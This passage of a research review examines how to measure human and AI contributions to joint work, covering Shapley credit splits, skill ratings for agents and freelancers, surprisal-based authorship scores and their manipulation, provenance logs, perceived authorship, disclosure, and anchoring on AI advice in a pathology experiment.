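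Random assignment prevents this bias if there are enough users, but an unbiased average may not apply to a particular user. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer support workers whose productivity rose by 15% on average with AI. Less experienced and less skilled workers got most of the gain, while the most experienced workers sometimes gave worse service.

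### Dividing the credit between two partners

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the result of joint work among the partners. Each partner's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the partners could join one at a time. With one person and one AI, there are only two orders.

In the hotel review experiment, people alone got 55% of the reviews right, the AI alone got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. The credit each receives for the joint score depends on which is counted first. Counting the person first gives them 55 points and the AI 14, while counting the AI first gives it 73 points and the person minus 4.

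| Order | Person adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first | 55 | 14 |
| AI first | −4 | 73 |
| Average | 25.5 | 43.5 |

The two averages add up to 69, the joint score. But this calculation assumes that with neither partner the score would be zero. Each review was either real or fake, so a coin toss would get about half of them right. If the count starts from 50, the person brings only 5 points when joining first, and the AI brings only 23:

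| Baseline | Person's credit | AI's credit | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 63% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 97% |

The people earned over a third of the credit with a baseline of zero but almost none with a baseline of 50, though the work was the same. A baseline of 50 makes more sense here because getting half the answers right takes no skill. A baseline of zero would suit a task such as writing a report, where doing nothing produces no report.

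Researchers who use Shapley values to explain which inputs affected a model's prediction have run into the same problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the baseline heavily influences the result and that a neutral one may not exist. People usually defend the Shapley value as the only rule with certain fair-sounding properties, such as giving nothing to a partner who never adds anything. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that this uniqueness means little in practice, because people can set up the calculation in many ways with very different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is milder, arguing that different baselines suit different questions and that researchers go wrong only when they don't state which one they used. That seems right for joint work too, so anyone who reports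 that an AI deserves 63% of the credit should also report the baseline.

Whatever the baseline, the gap between the two credits stays the same. In both tables the AI's credit exceeds the person's by 18 points, which is its lead when each works alone. The Shapley value also always splits equally between two partners whatever they gain or lose by working together. Suppose the people learn to spot the AI's mistakes, and the joint score rises from 69 to 79 while both solo scores stay the same. The AI gets half of the ten extra points, even though it hasn't changed.

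Shapley values, which divide a joint score between partners, can hide what each partner did, especially when neither can do much alone. If a person and an AI would each score zero alone but 80 together, each gets 40, whatever they did. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a mathematical version of this, in which inputs that matter only in combination all get equal credit regardless of their values. For mathematical research, *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) recommends describing what people and AI each did instead of giving percentages, because one side's step often makes the other's possible.

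### Rating people and agents from their joint scores

The Shapley value needs a score for the AI alone and describes only an average user. Another approach uses only joint scores and estimates the skills of every person and every assistant together. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CollabSkill* with five AI agents and 93 American freelancers, who came from 10 of the 20 sectors in a US government database of occupations. In 386 working sessions, the freelancers did tasks that matched their occupations, such as preparing documents or spreadsheets.

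An AI agent wrote a 100-point rubric for each task, with 40 points for accuracy, and two language models from different companies scored the work. On a sample of 135 pieces of work, these scores correlated at 0.66 with scores based on rubrics that people wrote, or 0.72 without three outliers. This correlation is high enough to compare groups, but a single session's score could be quite inaccurate.

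The rating system resembles those that rank players in online games. It assumes that:

joint score = agent's skill + person's skill + noise

Each skill starts with a rough estimate and a variance (the square of the standard deviation), which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Every new score changes the estimates for both the person and the agent. Suppose the current estimates are 40 for the agent and 30 for the person. The agent has done many sessions, so its variance is 25, while the person's is 100. The noise has a variance of 75.

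The predicted joint score is 70, but the pair scores 82. The rule divides the 12 extra points in proportion to the three variances, which add up to 200:

agent: 40 + 12 × 25 ÷ 200 = 41.5

person: 30 + 12 × 100 ÷ 200 = 36

The other 4.5 points count as noise. The person's estimate moves four times as far as the agent's because it was less certain to begin with. Both variances also shrink, to about 22 for the agent and 50 for the person.

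The estimates for the person and the agent are now linked, because if the person were weaker than estimated, the agent would have contributed more to their good result. Suppose the person next uses a second agent, which also has an estimate of 40 and a variance of 25. The prediction is 76, but the pair scores only 66. The person's estimate falls from 36 to 32.7 and the second agent's from 40 to 38.3. The first agent's estimate rises from 41.5 to 42.3, although it took no part in the session.

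People who have used more than one agent make it possible to separate a person's skill from the agent's. If Ann always uses agent A and scores 80, and Ben always uses agent B and scores 70, the gap could come from the people or the agents. If Ann then scores 75 with B, that suggests that A adds about five points more than B, and that Ann's skill adds about five more than Ben's. Not everyone has to use every agent, as long as chains of shared users connect all the agents.

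Even then, the scores can show only differences between agents and differences between people, because adding ten points to every agent's estimate and subtracting ten from every person's would leave every predicted score unchanged. The overall level of each group therefore depends on the starting estimates.

Shao and colleagues started everyone's skill estimate, human or AI, at zero with a variance of one. Under these assumptions, the agents' estimates must add up to the same total as the people's. The average session scored 78.6, and the five agents ended up between 70 and 77, which leaves about 4 points for each of the 93 people. With 93 agents and five people, the figures would have been roughly reversed, so the gap does not show that the agents did nearly all the work.

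### Which agent worked best with people?

The published ranking orders agents by estimated skill minus three times the estimate's standard deviation, so that an agent can't reach the top after a few lucky sessions. Shao and colleagues also had the three agents that run in a terminal (a text-only window) do 165 of the tasks alone, and looked up those agents' scores on three public benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), GDPval (professional tasks) and SciCode (scientific programming).

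| Agent | Model | Rating with people | Solo score, same tasks | SWE-bench Verified | GDPval | SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex, medium setting | 71.3 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Manus | Manus 1.6 Lite | 71.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3, automatic selection | 69.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 40.3 | 56.1 |

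Among the terminal agents, Claude Code ranked first when working with people, though Codex beat it on all four measures of the agents working alone. Gemini CLI came first on two of those measures, the study's own tasks and SciCode, but last when working with people. Claude Cowork, which has a graphical interface, ranked above Claude Code even though both used the same model. If that difference is real, it comes from the interface and the software around the model.

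The ranking is less certain than the ratings make it look. When Shao and colleagues recalculated the ratings from 10,000 random resamples of their data, Cowork came first 71.3% of the time and Claude Code 23.3%, whereas the rating formula gives a more than 99.9% chance that Cowork is better than Claude Code.

The formula gives each agent a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, which seems far too small. Group averages and correlations in the paper imply that session scores varied by about 23 points. With about 77 sessions per agent, a simple average would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Adjusting for who used the agent might reduce that, but is very unlikely to bring it down to 0.15. For comparison, Cowork leads Claude Code by only two points, and Claude Code leads Codex by 3.5.

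The top two agents and the last one stayed in the same order when the researchers left out any one worker or task, so no single person produced the result. But the solo scores on the same tasks are within about two points of each other, so it is risky to read much into their order. The study supports the claim that solo rankings can differ from rankings with people, but it is weaker evidence about which of these agents is the better partner. It also covers the agents of early 2026, so a company choosing one now would have to test the current versions.

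### Which people worked best with agents?

The researchers also used these ratings to rank the workers. When they compared graders' scores for joint work with scores for the same agent working alone, the top quarter of workers won 74% of the time and the bottom quarter 27%. This probably overstates the difference, because they used the same results to sort the workers into quarters. Someone with a few lucky sessions would be more likely to land in the top quarter, and those sessions would then count toward its wins. A fairer test would rank workers on some of their sessions and compare them on others.

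Workers who said they were more familiar with language models tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of about 0.3. Most of their attitudes to AI weren't significantly related to their ratings. The number of messages they sent didn't predict the score either, but sessions in which the worker told the agent who the output was for averaged 84.7, compared with 68.1 for the rest. Some tasks may have made the audience more obvious than others, so mentioning it didn't necessarily cause the 16.6-point difference.

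Each worker had only about four sessions, so individual ratings are rough, and Shao and colleagues warn employers against using them to screen staff. The researchers released the session data and rating code in August 2026, according to the website of Collaborative Gym, the research platform that includes CollabSkill. Others can therefore check how much the results depend on the model's assumptions.

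### Is working with AI a separate ability?

A CollabSkill rating can't show whether someone is good at working with AI or just good at the job. To separate the two, researchers also have to measure how well the same people work alone. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Riedl and Weidmann used 11,008 answers from ChatBench to estimate how well each of 667 people answers questions without help (solo ability) and with an AI (collaborative ability).

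Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of being right, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The model has one equation for each condition:

alone: log-odds = solo ability − question difficulty

with AI: log-odds = collaborative ability − question difficulty with AI

The estimates account for question difficulty, so someone who gets hard questions doesn't look less able than someone who gets easy ones. A further version splits collaborative ability into a part for the person and a part for the AI model. This gave average gains of 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and 24 with GPT-4o. The project's web page for the 2025 version of the paper gives 23 and 29, so the estimates depend noticeably on the analysis.

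Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the improvement that comes from the joint process and that neither the person's nor the AI's contribution alone can explain. The gains of 16 and 24 points are a broader measure, because they also include cases where the person copied a correct answer from the AI. GPT-4o alone scored about 15 points higher than people alone, so copying could account for much of the gain with GPT-4o. Llama alone scored 39%, compared with 55.5% for people alone, so copying can explain the gain with Llama only if people were good at choosing which answers to copy.

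To look for gains beyond copying the AI's answers, Riedl and Weidmann separated questions the AI could answer by itself from those it couldn't. People improved on both kinds, though by less on questions the AI couldn't answer alone. Those who gained most on one kind also tended to gain most on the other (correlation 0.80). However, Riedl and Weidmann sorted the questions by how the models did without written reasoning. The models could reason in writing during the chats, so some of the "unsolvable" questions may have been easy for GPT-4o in that setting. The earlier finding that pairs beat the better partner by 4.6 points on questions hard for both is stronger evidence, because it relies on answers the models gave with written reasoning.

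### How separate are the two abilities?

Across the whole sample, the correlation between people's ability alone and their ability with AI was 0.34. It would be almost perfect if working with AI only required being good at the subject. But most people had answered only three questions alone, and the typical uncertainty in a person's solo ability was larger than the differences between people. The model therefore pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, which makes it possible to study the group but not to rank individuals.

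Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.64 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.79), which is probably the better estimate. Even at the top of that interval, solo ability would account for only about 62% of the variation in collaborative ability.

The correlation between solo and collaborative ability is better compared with the correlation between two estimates of solo ability than with 1. When Riedl and Weidmann estimated solo ability separately from two rounds of solo questions, the estimates correlated at 0.82 (0.61 to 0.98), an interval that overlaps with the one for solo and collaborative ability. A model with separate solo and collaborative abilities still predicted unseen answers better than a model with a single ability, including among people with six solo questions. The evidence therefore favours a distinct collaborative ability,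 but doesn't show that it is only weakly related to skill at the task.

Skill at working with an AI may depend on working out what information the AI has and what it still needs. In one study, a language model rated people's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of this. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but not clearly better alone. The main measure also gave credit for greeting or thanking the AI. A narrower measure that left these out was more strongly related to performance with the AI.

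The ratings are based on the same messages that prompted the AI's answers, so they might only measure how clear the instructions were. Riedl and Weidmann adjusted for the messages' length, readability and spelling, among other things, and the ratings were still related to the quality of the AI's answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause and effect. A trial could test for it by teaching a randomly chosen half of users to think about what the AI doesn't know, then comparing the two groups' results.

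Multiple-choice questions also limit the conclusions. Each has one right answer, which people can sometimes guess. People who already do well have little room to improve, which partly explains why differences between people narrowed with AI. The variance in ability fell by 59%, and the standard deviation by about 35%. Unlike a set of separate questions, a report or a program has no such ceiling, and a person's early decisions can affect everything that comes later.

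### One-way advice as a check

A statistical model might show a special collaborative gain whatever data it was fitted to. To check for this, Riedl and Weidmann re-analysed the 65,840 answers from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which the AI showed a fixed answer and people couldn't ask it anything.

| Task | AI alone, % right | Change from human alone when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
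|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84 | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84 | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Law school questions | 65 | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The method showed no gains where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't automatically produce gains. But the two datasets differ in their tasks and kinds of AI, as well as in whether people could talk to the AI, so comparing them doesn't prove that conversation caused the gains in ChatBench.

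Riedl and Weidmann calculated how well people would do if they followed the AI whenever it was right and otherwise answered as they would alone. The actual pairs of person and AI achieved only 21% to 38% of the possible improvement over the better partner.

Each person in this dataset worked either alone or with the AI, so nobody can separately estimate a person's ability alone and their ability with the AI. Good judgement can still be separated from a tendency to follow the AI. Someone who follows it readily will look skilled when it is usually right and unskilled when it is often wrong. On the book reviews, people differed about half as much in this tendency as in judgement, and on the other two tasks they differed nearly as much in the tendency as in judgement.

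### Do the contributions add up?

That is a problem for any rating that adds a fixed skill for the person to a fixed skill for the AI. Suppose Ann always accepts the AI's answer, while Ben checks it and sometimes overrules it:

| | AI that is right 90% of the time | AI that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's joint score | 90 | 60 |
| Ben's joint score | 85 | 75 |

Ben averages 80 and Ann averages 75, so an additive model rates Ben as more skilled and predicts that he will score five points higher than Ann with either AI. But Ann scores higher with the first AI, and her score with it is little help in predicting her score with the second.

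Whether contributions add up also depends on the scale. CollabSkill adds points, while Riedl and Weidmann add log-odds. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes one person from 50% to 73%, but another from 90% to only 96%. The same boost is 23 points for the first person and 6 for the second, so contributions that add up in log-odds would not add up in points.

An AI's contribution probably also varies from person to person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that the value of an AI's information depends on how much of it the person already has. A more accurate AI can help someone less than a weaker one if it mostly repeats what they know. *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which people improved more when the AI had more information that they lacked.

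Riedl and Weidmann used several tests for departures from additivity. They found no sign that some people gained more on hard questions while others gained more on easy ones. The test for this had at least an 80% chance of detecting such differences if their variance was more than 16% of the variance in people's overall gains, but it could have missed smaller ones.

Another analysis did find that contributions interact. Each unit of solo ability contributed only about half as much with AI as without it, but collaborative skill helped slightly more on questions that the AI was good at. Including these interactions improved predictions only modestly, so adding contributions in log-odds seems a reasonable approximation for these questions.

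ChatBench doesn't test whether particular people work better with particular assistants, because each person used only one model. CollabSkill's rankings rest on an assumption about this. Its workers used several agents, but each had only about four sessions, so it would be hard to tell a good match from a lucky session.

To test whether some people work better with particular assistants, a study could have each person use every assistant at least twice, on different tasks in random order. With five assistants, that means at least ten sessions per person. The researchers could then fit one model that only adds the person's skill and the assistant's, and another that also allows for good and bad matches, and see which better predicts sessions they had held back. If the second model predicts better, a single ranking of assistants isn't enough, and buyers should look at the results for people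 like their own staff.

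## Deciding who contributed what to a single document

Skill ratings based on many sessions can't show who contributed what to one report. For a single document, people often treat three questions as one: how much of the text the person supplied, how much credit others think the person deserves, and who is responsible if the text is wrong.

Suppose a safety officer asks an AI for a notice about storing chemicals, changes two words and signs it. Colleagues who know this may give her little credit for the notice, but she may be fully responsible if it is wrong and someone gets hurt.

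### Measuring contribution by predictability

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a score for the first question. Their idea is that if a person's input makes the final text much easier to predict, then much of the information in the text came from that person. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the final text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives the probability of each token, given the ones before it.
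2. Each probability becomes a surprisal, which is minus its logarithm. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9. Adding these up gives the surprisal of the whole text.
3. The model repeats the calculation with the person's input placed before the text.
4. The score is one minus the second total divided by the first:

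score = 1 − (surprisal given the person's input) ÷ (surprisal without it)

If giving the model the input lowers the text's surprisal from 100 units to 40, the score is 1 − 40 ÷ 100 = 0.6, or 60% human.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues collected news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They had AI models either polish the full text or write a new one from a summary, a title or just a subject. As expected, scores were highest for polishing and fell each time the models were given less to work from.

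They also asked people to compare 1,500 pairs of texts and say which had the larger human contribution. The score agreed with 96% of these judgements. However, the researchers left out pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less. Most disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2, so agreement would probably be lower among the pairs they left out.

A second version of the score needs only the finished text. It estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text, and it matched 93% of the same judgements. Xie and colleagues warn that both versions measure information, not creativity or authorship.

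### Eight random codes

Amin, Lu and Yin showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (October 2026) that the score is easy to manipulate. They also pointed out that in the original tests, the inputs with more information contained more of the article's substance, so the tests couldn't show which of the two the score was measuring.

To separate them, Amin and colleagues added information that had no substance. They gave seven AI models the titles of 300 news articles and asked for an article on each. In one version of the request, they also told the model to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". The codes raised the average score by 13 to 27 points, depending on the model. In a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B, the codes added 20 points to the score for a title, while replacing the title with a summary of the article added only 17.

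Articles with and without codes also differ in other ways, so the researchers kept each article fixed and changed only the prompt that the evaluating model saw. Articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 85% human when the prompt included the codes and 15% when the codes were removed. So an AI company with the full prompt and a teacher who had seen only part of it could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

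The codes have such a large effect because the score is an average that weights each part of the text by its surprisal, whatever its length or importance. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, but a random code is almost impossible to guess unless the prompt contains it.

In Amin and colleagues' example, the body of an article has a surprisal of 400 and a score of 0.40. The codes have a surprisal of 100 and a score of 0.95, because the prompt makes them almost certain. The body therefore gets 80% of the weight and the codes 20%:

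0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The codes raise the score by 11 points without adding anything to the story. They pull the average toward their own score, so they raise only scores lower than their own. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding codes to an AI-polished human draft made no difference because the draft already scored about as high as the codes.

The version that needs no prompt has a related weakness, because it treats unusual text as a sign of human work. Adding eight codes to Llama's articles raised its estimate of the human contribution from 36% to 68%.

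The score can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Names, quotations and figures are as easy to copy as random codes and are also hard to guess, so a prompt full of them will tend to score higher than one that supplies an original argument in ordinary words. Ignoring all such details when calculating the score would also remove real contributions, such as a scientist's measurements. One could argue that even random codes deserve credit because the person supplied them, and in a laboratory protocol an identifier may be important. In a news story, a reader would notice them. Subtler tricks, such as asking for rare words, had little or no effect in small trials with one model.

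### Who wrote the prompt?

Even a score that measured substance perfectly could not show whether a student came up with the argument they gave the AI. Suppose one student works out an argument, types it into a chat window and asks the AI to turn it into an essay. Another student gets the same argument from a different AI, then gives it to the first AI with the same request. The prompts and essays are identical, so any score calculated from them must be the same for both students.

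Suppose the first student contributed 60% and the second contributed nothing. A score of 60% is right for the first student but 60 points too high for the second. A score of 30% is off by 30 points for both, and any other score is off by more for one of them. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that if the prompt could have come from a machine, the largest possible error is at least half the contribution that the prompt seems to show.

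A better language model can't fix this, because the missing fact is not in the transcript. It might learn that most students write their own prompts, which would help a researcher estimate the average for a class, but a disciplinary panel couldn't use it to establish what one particular student did.

### Keeping a record of the work

The alternative is to collect evidence while people work. A provenance record is a log of who typed, pasted, accepted or changed what in a document. It can combine the document's revision history with the prompts and the AI's replies.

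The writing tool has to record where each sentence came from at the time of writing. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested an editor that shows an AI suggestion in grey and turns it black when the writer accepts it. The colours help the writer decide whether to accept a suggestion, but the finished page looks the same whoever wrote each sentence, so a reader would need a saved log to identify the AI's sentences later.

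More questions about who did what can be answered when records are more detailed. *CreditMap* describes a ledger for scientific work by people and AI, and tests it with 250 such questions. With the full ledger, 94% of the questions could be answered correctly, compared with 72% for a version with only roles and a timeline, and 18% for CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles that many journals use. With a yes-or-no statement about AI use, none could be answered correctly, because it gives no details.

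Even a complete log doesn't give a single percentage for each contributor's share. Suppose an AI writes a 400-word draft, and a person deletes 150 words and adds 50. She wrote 17% of the final 300 words. But she also chose what to cut, and the cuts may have improved the report more than the new words did. If she had rejected three earlier drafts before accepting this one, her share of the final words would still be 17%. A log that includes the rejected drafts would show that she made a choice, but not how much thought she put into it.

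Ideas are harder to trace than words, because a writer may put the AI's argument in her own words, or the AI may write out an argument she described in a meeting. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) tries to capture some of this by breaking the goal of a conversation into specific requirements and tracing which messages introduced or influenced each one. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), work of this kind by Kim and colleagues suggests that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on its detailed requirements, and that users don't always notice this influence.

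A log also misses whatever happens outside it. If someone reads an AI's answer on a phone and types it into a document, the log will show ordinary human typing. Logs narrow down what could have happened, but a determined person can still mislead. Logs also reveal a lot about how a person works, and as the experiment with freelancers showed, people may use AI less when someone with power over their careers can see how they used it.

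### How much credit people give an AI

People consider more than word count when they assign credit for a document. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing something at work with a partner, and to say who should be credited as an author for different contributions. The partner was an AI for about half of the participants and a human colleague for the rest.

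The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 meaning equal authorship.

| What the partner does | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes most of the text | +0.59 | +1.19 |
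| Writes all the text | +2.05 | +2.70 |
| Writes a complete text without being asked | +2.48 | +2.04 |

Participants gave the AI less credit than a human colleague for 15 of the 17 contributions in the study, and 11 of these differences were statistically significant. In the two exceptions, the partner acted without being asked, and the differences could be due to chance. Participants also gave both kinds of partner more credit for changing the content than for improving the form.

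Their comments suggest several reasons for giving the AI less credit. Some saw it as a tool, like a spellchecker. Others said the person had to write the prompts, or a human had to take responsibility for publishing the result. Some also mentioned the person's effort, but nobody mentioned the AI's.

The participants gave opinions about imaginary documents. They all came from one company, and almost a third of them worked on generative AI. The wording also cast them as the writer, which may have encouraged them to claim more credit. A manager or a reader might divide the credit differently.

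### Who feels like the author

In the first experiment in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited one that GPT-3 had written, chose one from three that GPT-3 had written, and simply received another. They then uploaded each postcard to a website and filled in a blank field for the author.

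People tended to say that the three kinds of AI postcard belonged to the AI. But for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author or co-author. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

In a second experiment, 96 people each received two postcards. The researchers said that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, though GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose each postcard's author from a list. For the postcard attributed to the AI, 71 people chose the AI, and for the other, 79 chose Sasha.

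This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that people give AI less credit than human helpers, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Draxler and colleagues report a test statistic of 31.92 for the difference, but the test they name can't give more than 8 when the two counts differ by eight people. The difference between the experiments is larger. Among people who simply received an AI postcard, 23% named the AI when the field was blank and 74% when the AI was on the list. The experiments differed in other ways too, but an organisation that wants people to mention AI should probably list it on the form.

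People's sense of authorship is also a poor guide to how much they wrote. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with AI suggestions of at most one sentence each. Their sense of ownership was 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the AI-assisted documents. Some of this drop could come from the kind of document, since they wrote only the email without AI.

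Half the participants got suggestions based on a sample of their own writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although AI text made up about five percentage points more of their documents. Suggestions that sound like the writer can apparently increase the writer's sense of ownership while reducing the share the person wrote.

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) measured both felt and actual authorship. In the study, 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1 and rated, after each exchange, how confident they were that they could do the task alone. Afterwards, they rated how much they felt like the author and how much control they felt they had. To measure actual authorship, the researchers calculated how closely the essay resembled the AI's text in wording and meaning, leaving out anything the person had already told the AI.

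| Confidence during the task | People | Felt like the author | Similarity to the AI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed stable | 171 | Most | Lower than in the group whose confidence fell |
| Fell, then recovered | 33 | In between | Not clearly different from either group |
| Fell | 83 | Least | Higher than in the stable group |

Felt and actual authorship therefore differed in the same direction between the stable group and the group whose confidence fell. But the researchers only compared each measure between groups, so the results don't show how well a person's feeling of authorship matches what they contributed. They also don't show whether losing confidence led people to use more of the AI's text or using more of it lowered their confidence. People whose confidence fell asked the AI to edit their text more often than the stable group did, while those who recovered asked for feedback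 more often than those who didn't.

### Disclosure and responsibility

*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (Fang and Lee, 2025) distinguishes disclosure, which means stating whether a writer used AI, from attribution, which means specifying how and how much. A writer can disclose AI use in a single sentence, but attribution needs something closer to a provenance record.

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, showed 727 people descriptions of AI-assisted writing and asked them to judge as either a reader or a writer whether disclosure was necessary. Those judging as readers were more likely to think the writer should disclose the AI's role. People also considered disclosure more necessary when the writer used a lot of the AI's text directly or could not have produced the work without the AI. The amount of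 effort the writer had made had no significant effect.

Readers and writers disagreed most about cases where the writer let the AI take the lead. Readers were more likely to want disclosure in these cases, but writers were less likely to think it necessary. If people behave as they answered, voluntary disclosure will be least reliable in some of the cases where readers most want it.

Neither disclosure nor a detailed log settles who is responsible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that who should answer for harm depends on the obligations and norms of the setting, so a record of contributions can't determine it. In 2023, for example, two lawyers submitted a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A log could have shown that the citations came from ChatGPT, but the lawyers were still responsible for checking them.

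Many publishers refuse to list an AI as an author. He et al. quote the journal *Nature*'s explanation that authorship carries accountability, which can't be applied to language models. An employer can follow the same principle by naming, before work starts, the person who must check and approve the document. The provenance record can then help show whether that person opened the sources or approved a 40-page report two minutes after the AI finished it.

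## Testing whether AI suggestions pulled the result toward them

A provenance record can show that someone changed an estimate after reading an AI's suggestion, but not what they would have decided without it. Anchoring occurs when seeing a suggestion pulls the final result toward it, whether or not the suggestion is right. Someone who moves an estimate partway toward the AI's number may be anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. Someone who drops a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one may be showing this bias. People can also miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

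Employers often rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, and this can work less well if the person sees the AI's answer first. Suppose an AI gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and a person working alone would get eight of those 10 right. If the person judges every case before seeing the AI's answer, and somebody correctly resolves each disagreement, two errors will remain. If the person sees the AI's answer first and abandons four of their eight right answers because of it, six will remain. The person's check is no longer independent, so agreement between the person and the AI is weaker evidence that they are right.

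### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice. People give a first estimate, see the advice and then give a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

If someone first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites typical weights of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.54 for family doctors using an AI to assess cancer risk.

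The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, and it is unreliable when the two are close. Someone who moves from 50 to 53 after seeing advice of 51 gets a weight of 3, and someone who moves from 50 to 48 after the same advice gets −2. Researchers often change values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, but this hides people who overshoot the advice or move away from it.

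Rosbach and colleagues also use a version that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. This version ignores direction, so with a first estimate of 40 and advice of 60, someone who moves toward the advice to 45 and someone who moves away from it to 30 both score 0.25.

Another solution is regression, which fits one equation to all the cases:

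final = constant + a × first + b × advice

Here *b* is the weight on the advice and *a* is the weight on the person's own first estimate. Cases where the advice equals the first estimate no longer cause an error. But if the person and the AI use the same information, their estimates may be so similar that the regression can't reliably separate the two weights.

The measured pull toward advice can depend on how it is calculated. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports both a pooled estimate, which gives more weight to cases where the first estimate and the advice are far apart, and an average of individual ratios (movement divided by gap), which leaves out gaps of less than five units. Suppose someone moves two units toward advice that is two units away, then four units toward advice that is 20 units away. Without the five-unit cutoff, the two ratios, 1 and 0.2, average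 0.6. The pooled estimate is 0.21, because the second case counts 100 times as much as the first.

### An experiment with pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working system, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

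| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the overturned cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

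Across all images, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55. Time pressure increased the weight on the AI's estimate. It did not increase the number of correct answers that were overturned, but the errors in those cases were larger.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of a threshold as the true value. The threshold was 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. When using the AI, experts switched to its side of the threshold 67 times. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The average error still fell. This was possible because a small move across the threshold can make a right answer wrong, while a large improvement on one side of it doesn't change whether the answer is right.

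The 38 cases are about 7% of all 560 judgements made with the AI, including those where its advice was right. If there were, say, 140 cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, the experts would have given up their right answer in 27% of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US military academy West Point with the general public, counts only the trials where the AI's advice was wrong, so its rates aren't comparable with the 7%.

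The pathology experiment may also overstate the AI's influence, because it had no group that judged the images twice without AI. If an expert's first estimate happens to be much too high, the second will probably be lower and closer to the truth, even without help. If the AI's estimate is also near the truth, the expert's second estimate will move toward it even if the expert ignores it. Some of the 38 reversals might therefore have happened without AI. Hurried estimates also vary more, which could explain part of the increase under time pressure.

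The same problem affects a comparison that seems to show good judgement. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first one, and 0.30 when it was further away. But the first group contains more of the expert's worst estimates, which would tend to improve on a second attempt.

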